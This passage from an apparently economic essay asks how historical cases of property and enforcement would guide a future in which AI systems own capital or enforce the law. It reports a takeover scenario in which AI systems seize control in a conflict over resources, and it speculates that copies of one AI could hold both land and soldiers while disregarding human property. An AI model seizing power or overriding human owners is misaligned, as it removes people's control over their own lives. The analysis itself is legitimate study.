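In a companion paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) drop the assumption that people avoid a takeover. They think people might hand over decisions to keep up with competitors, or AI systems might seize control in a conflict over energy and raw materials. They think either kind of takeover would be irreversible, because AI capabilities would keep growing faster than human ones. That forecast is based on growth rates, and would be weaker if people could use some AI systems to restrain others.

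### Who owns and who enforces

How much we can learn from the historical cases depends on whether people or machines own the capital, and on which of the two enforces the law.

If AI systems owned most of the capital but people still ran the courts, police and army, the past would be a fairly good guide. Like Edward I's creditors, AI owners would have wealth but no means of defending it. They would lack the British landowners' relatives in the cavalry and veto in the House of Lords, and the foreign government that stood behind Anaconda in Chile. Their power would come from what they could withhold. Mitterrand and Truss abandoned policies under pressure from investors who held far less than 90 per cent of their countries' capital, and Iran took over its oil industry but then couldn't sell the oil. A government could therefore defeat AI owners by force, but might not be able to bear the economic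 losses that followed.

If people owned the capital and machines enforced the law, evidence from mutinies, strikes and mass wars would lose most of its value, including Scheve and Stasavage's evidence on conscription and high taxes. An elected government with reliable machines could overrule a billionaire more easily than any past government could, but it could also ignore its voters more easily. Oil states are the best evidence on ignoring voters, although their rulers still need soldiers to obey. If a few owners controlled the machines instead, the oligarchs Winters describes as disarmed would be armed again without having to recruit anyone, and medieval lords would be a better guide to their power than California's billionaires.

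Historical cases would be least useful as a guide if AI systems both owned the capital and enforced the law. British landowners came close to doing both, yet they gave up power partly because rival parties wanted farm labourers' votes and feared unrest. AI systems might not need human votes or have much fear of unrest. Much would depend on whether the systems that owned property shared aims with those that enforced the law. MacArthur's soldiers could enforce land reform because they had no ties to Japanese landlords, whereas copies of a single AI system might own the land and command the soldiers.

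North and Weingast's argument about investment doesn't depend on the ruler being human, so it would still apply if AI systems held power. Those systems would have a reason to respect the property of anyone whose investment they needed. They probably wouldn't need investment from people who owned a tiny and shrinking share of the capital and whose work was worth almost nothing.
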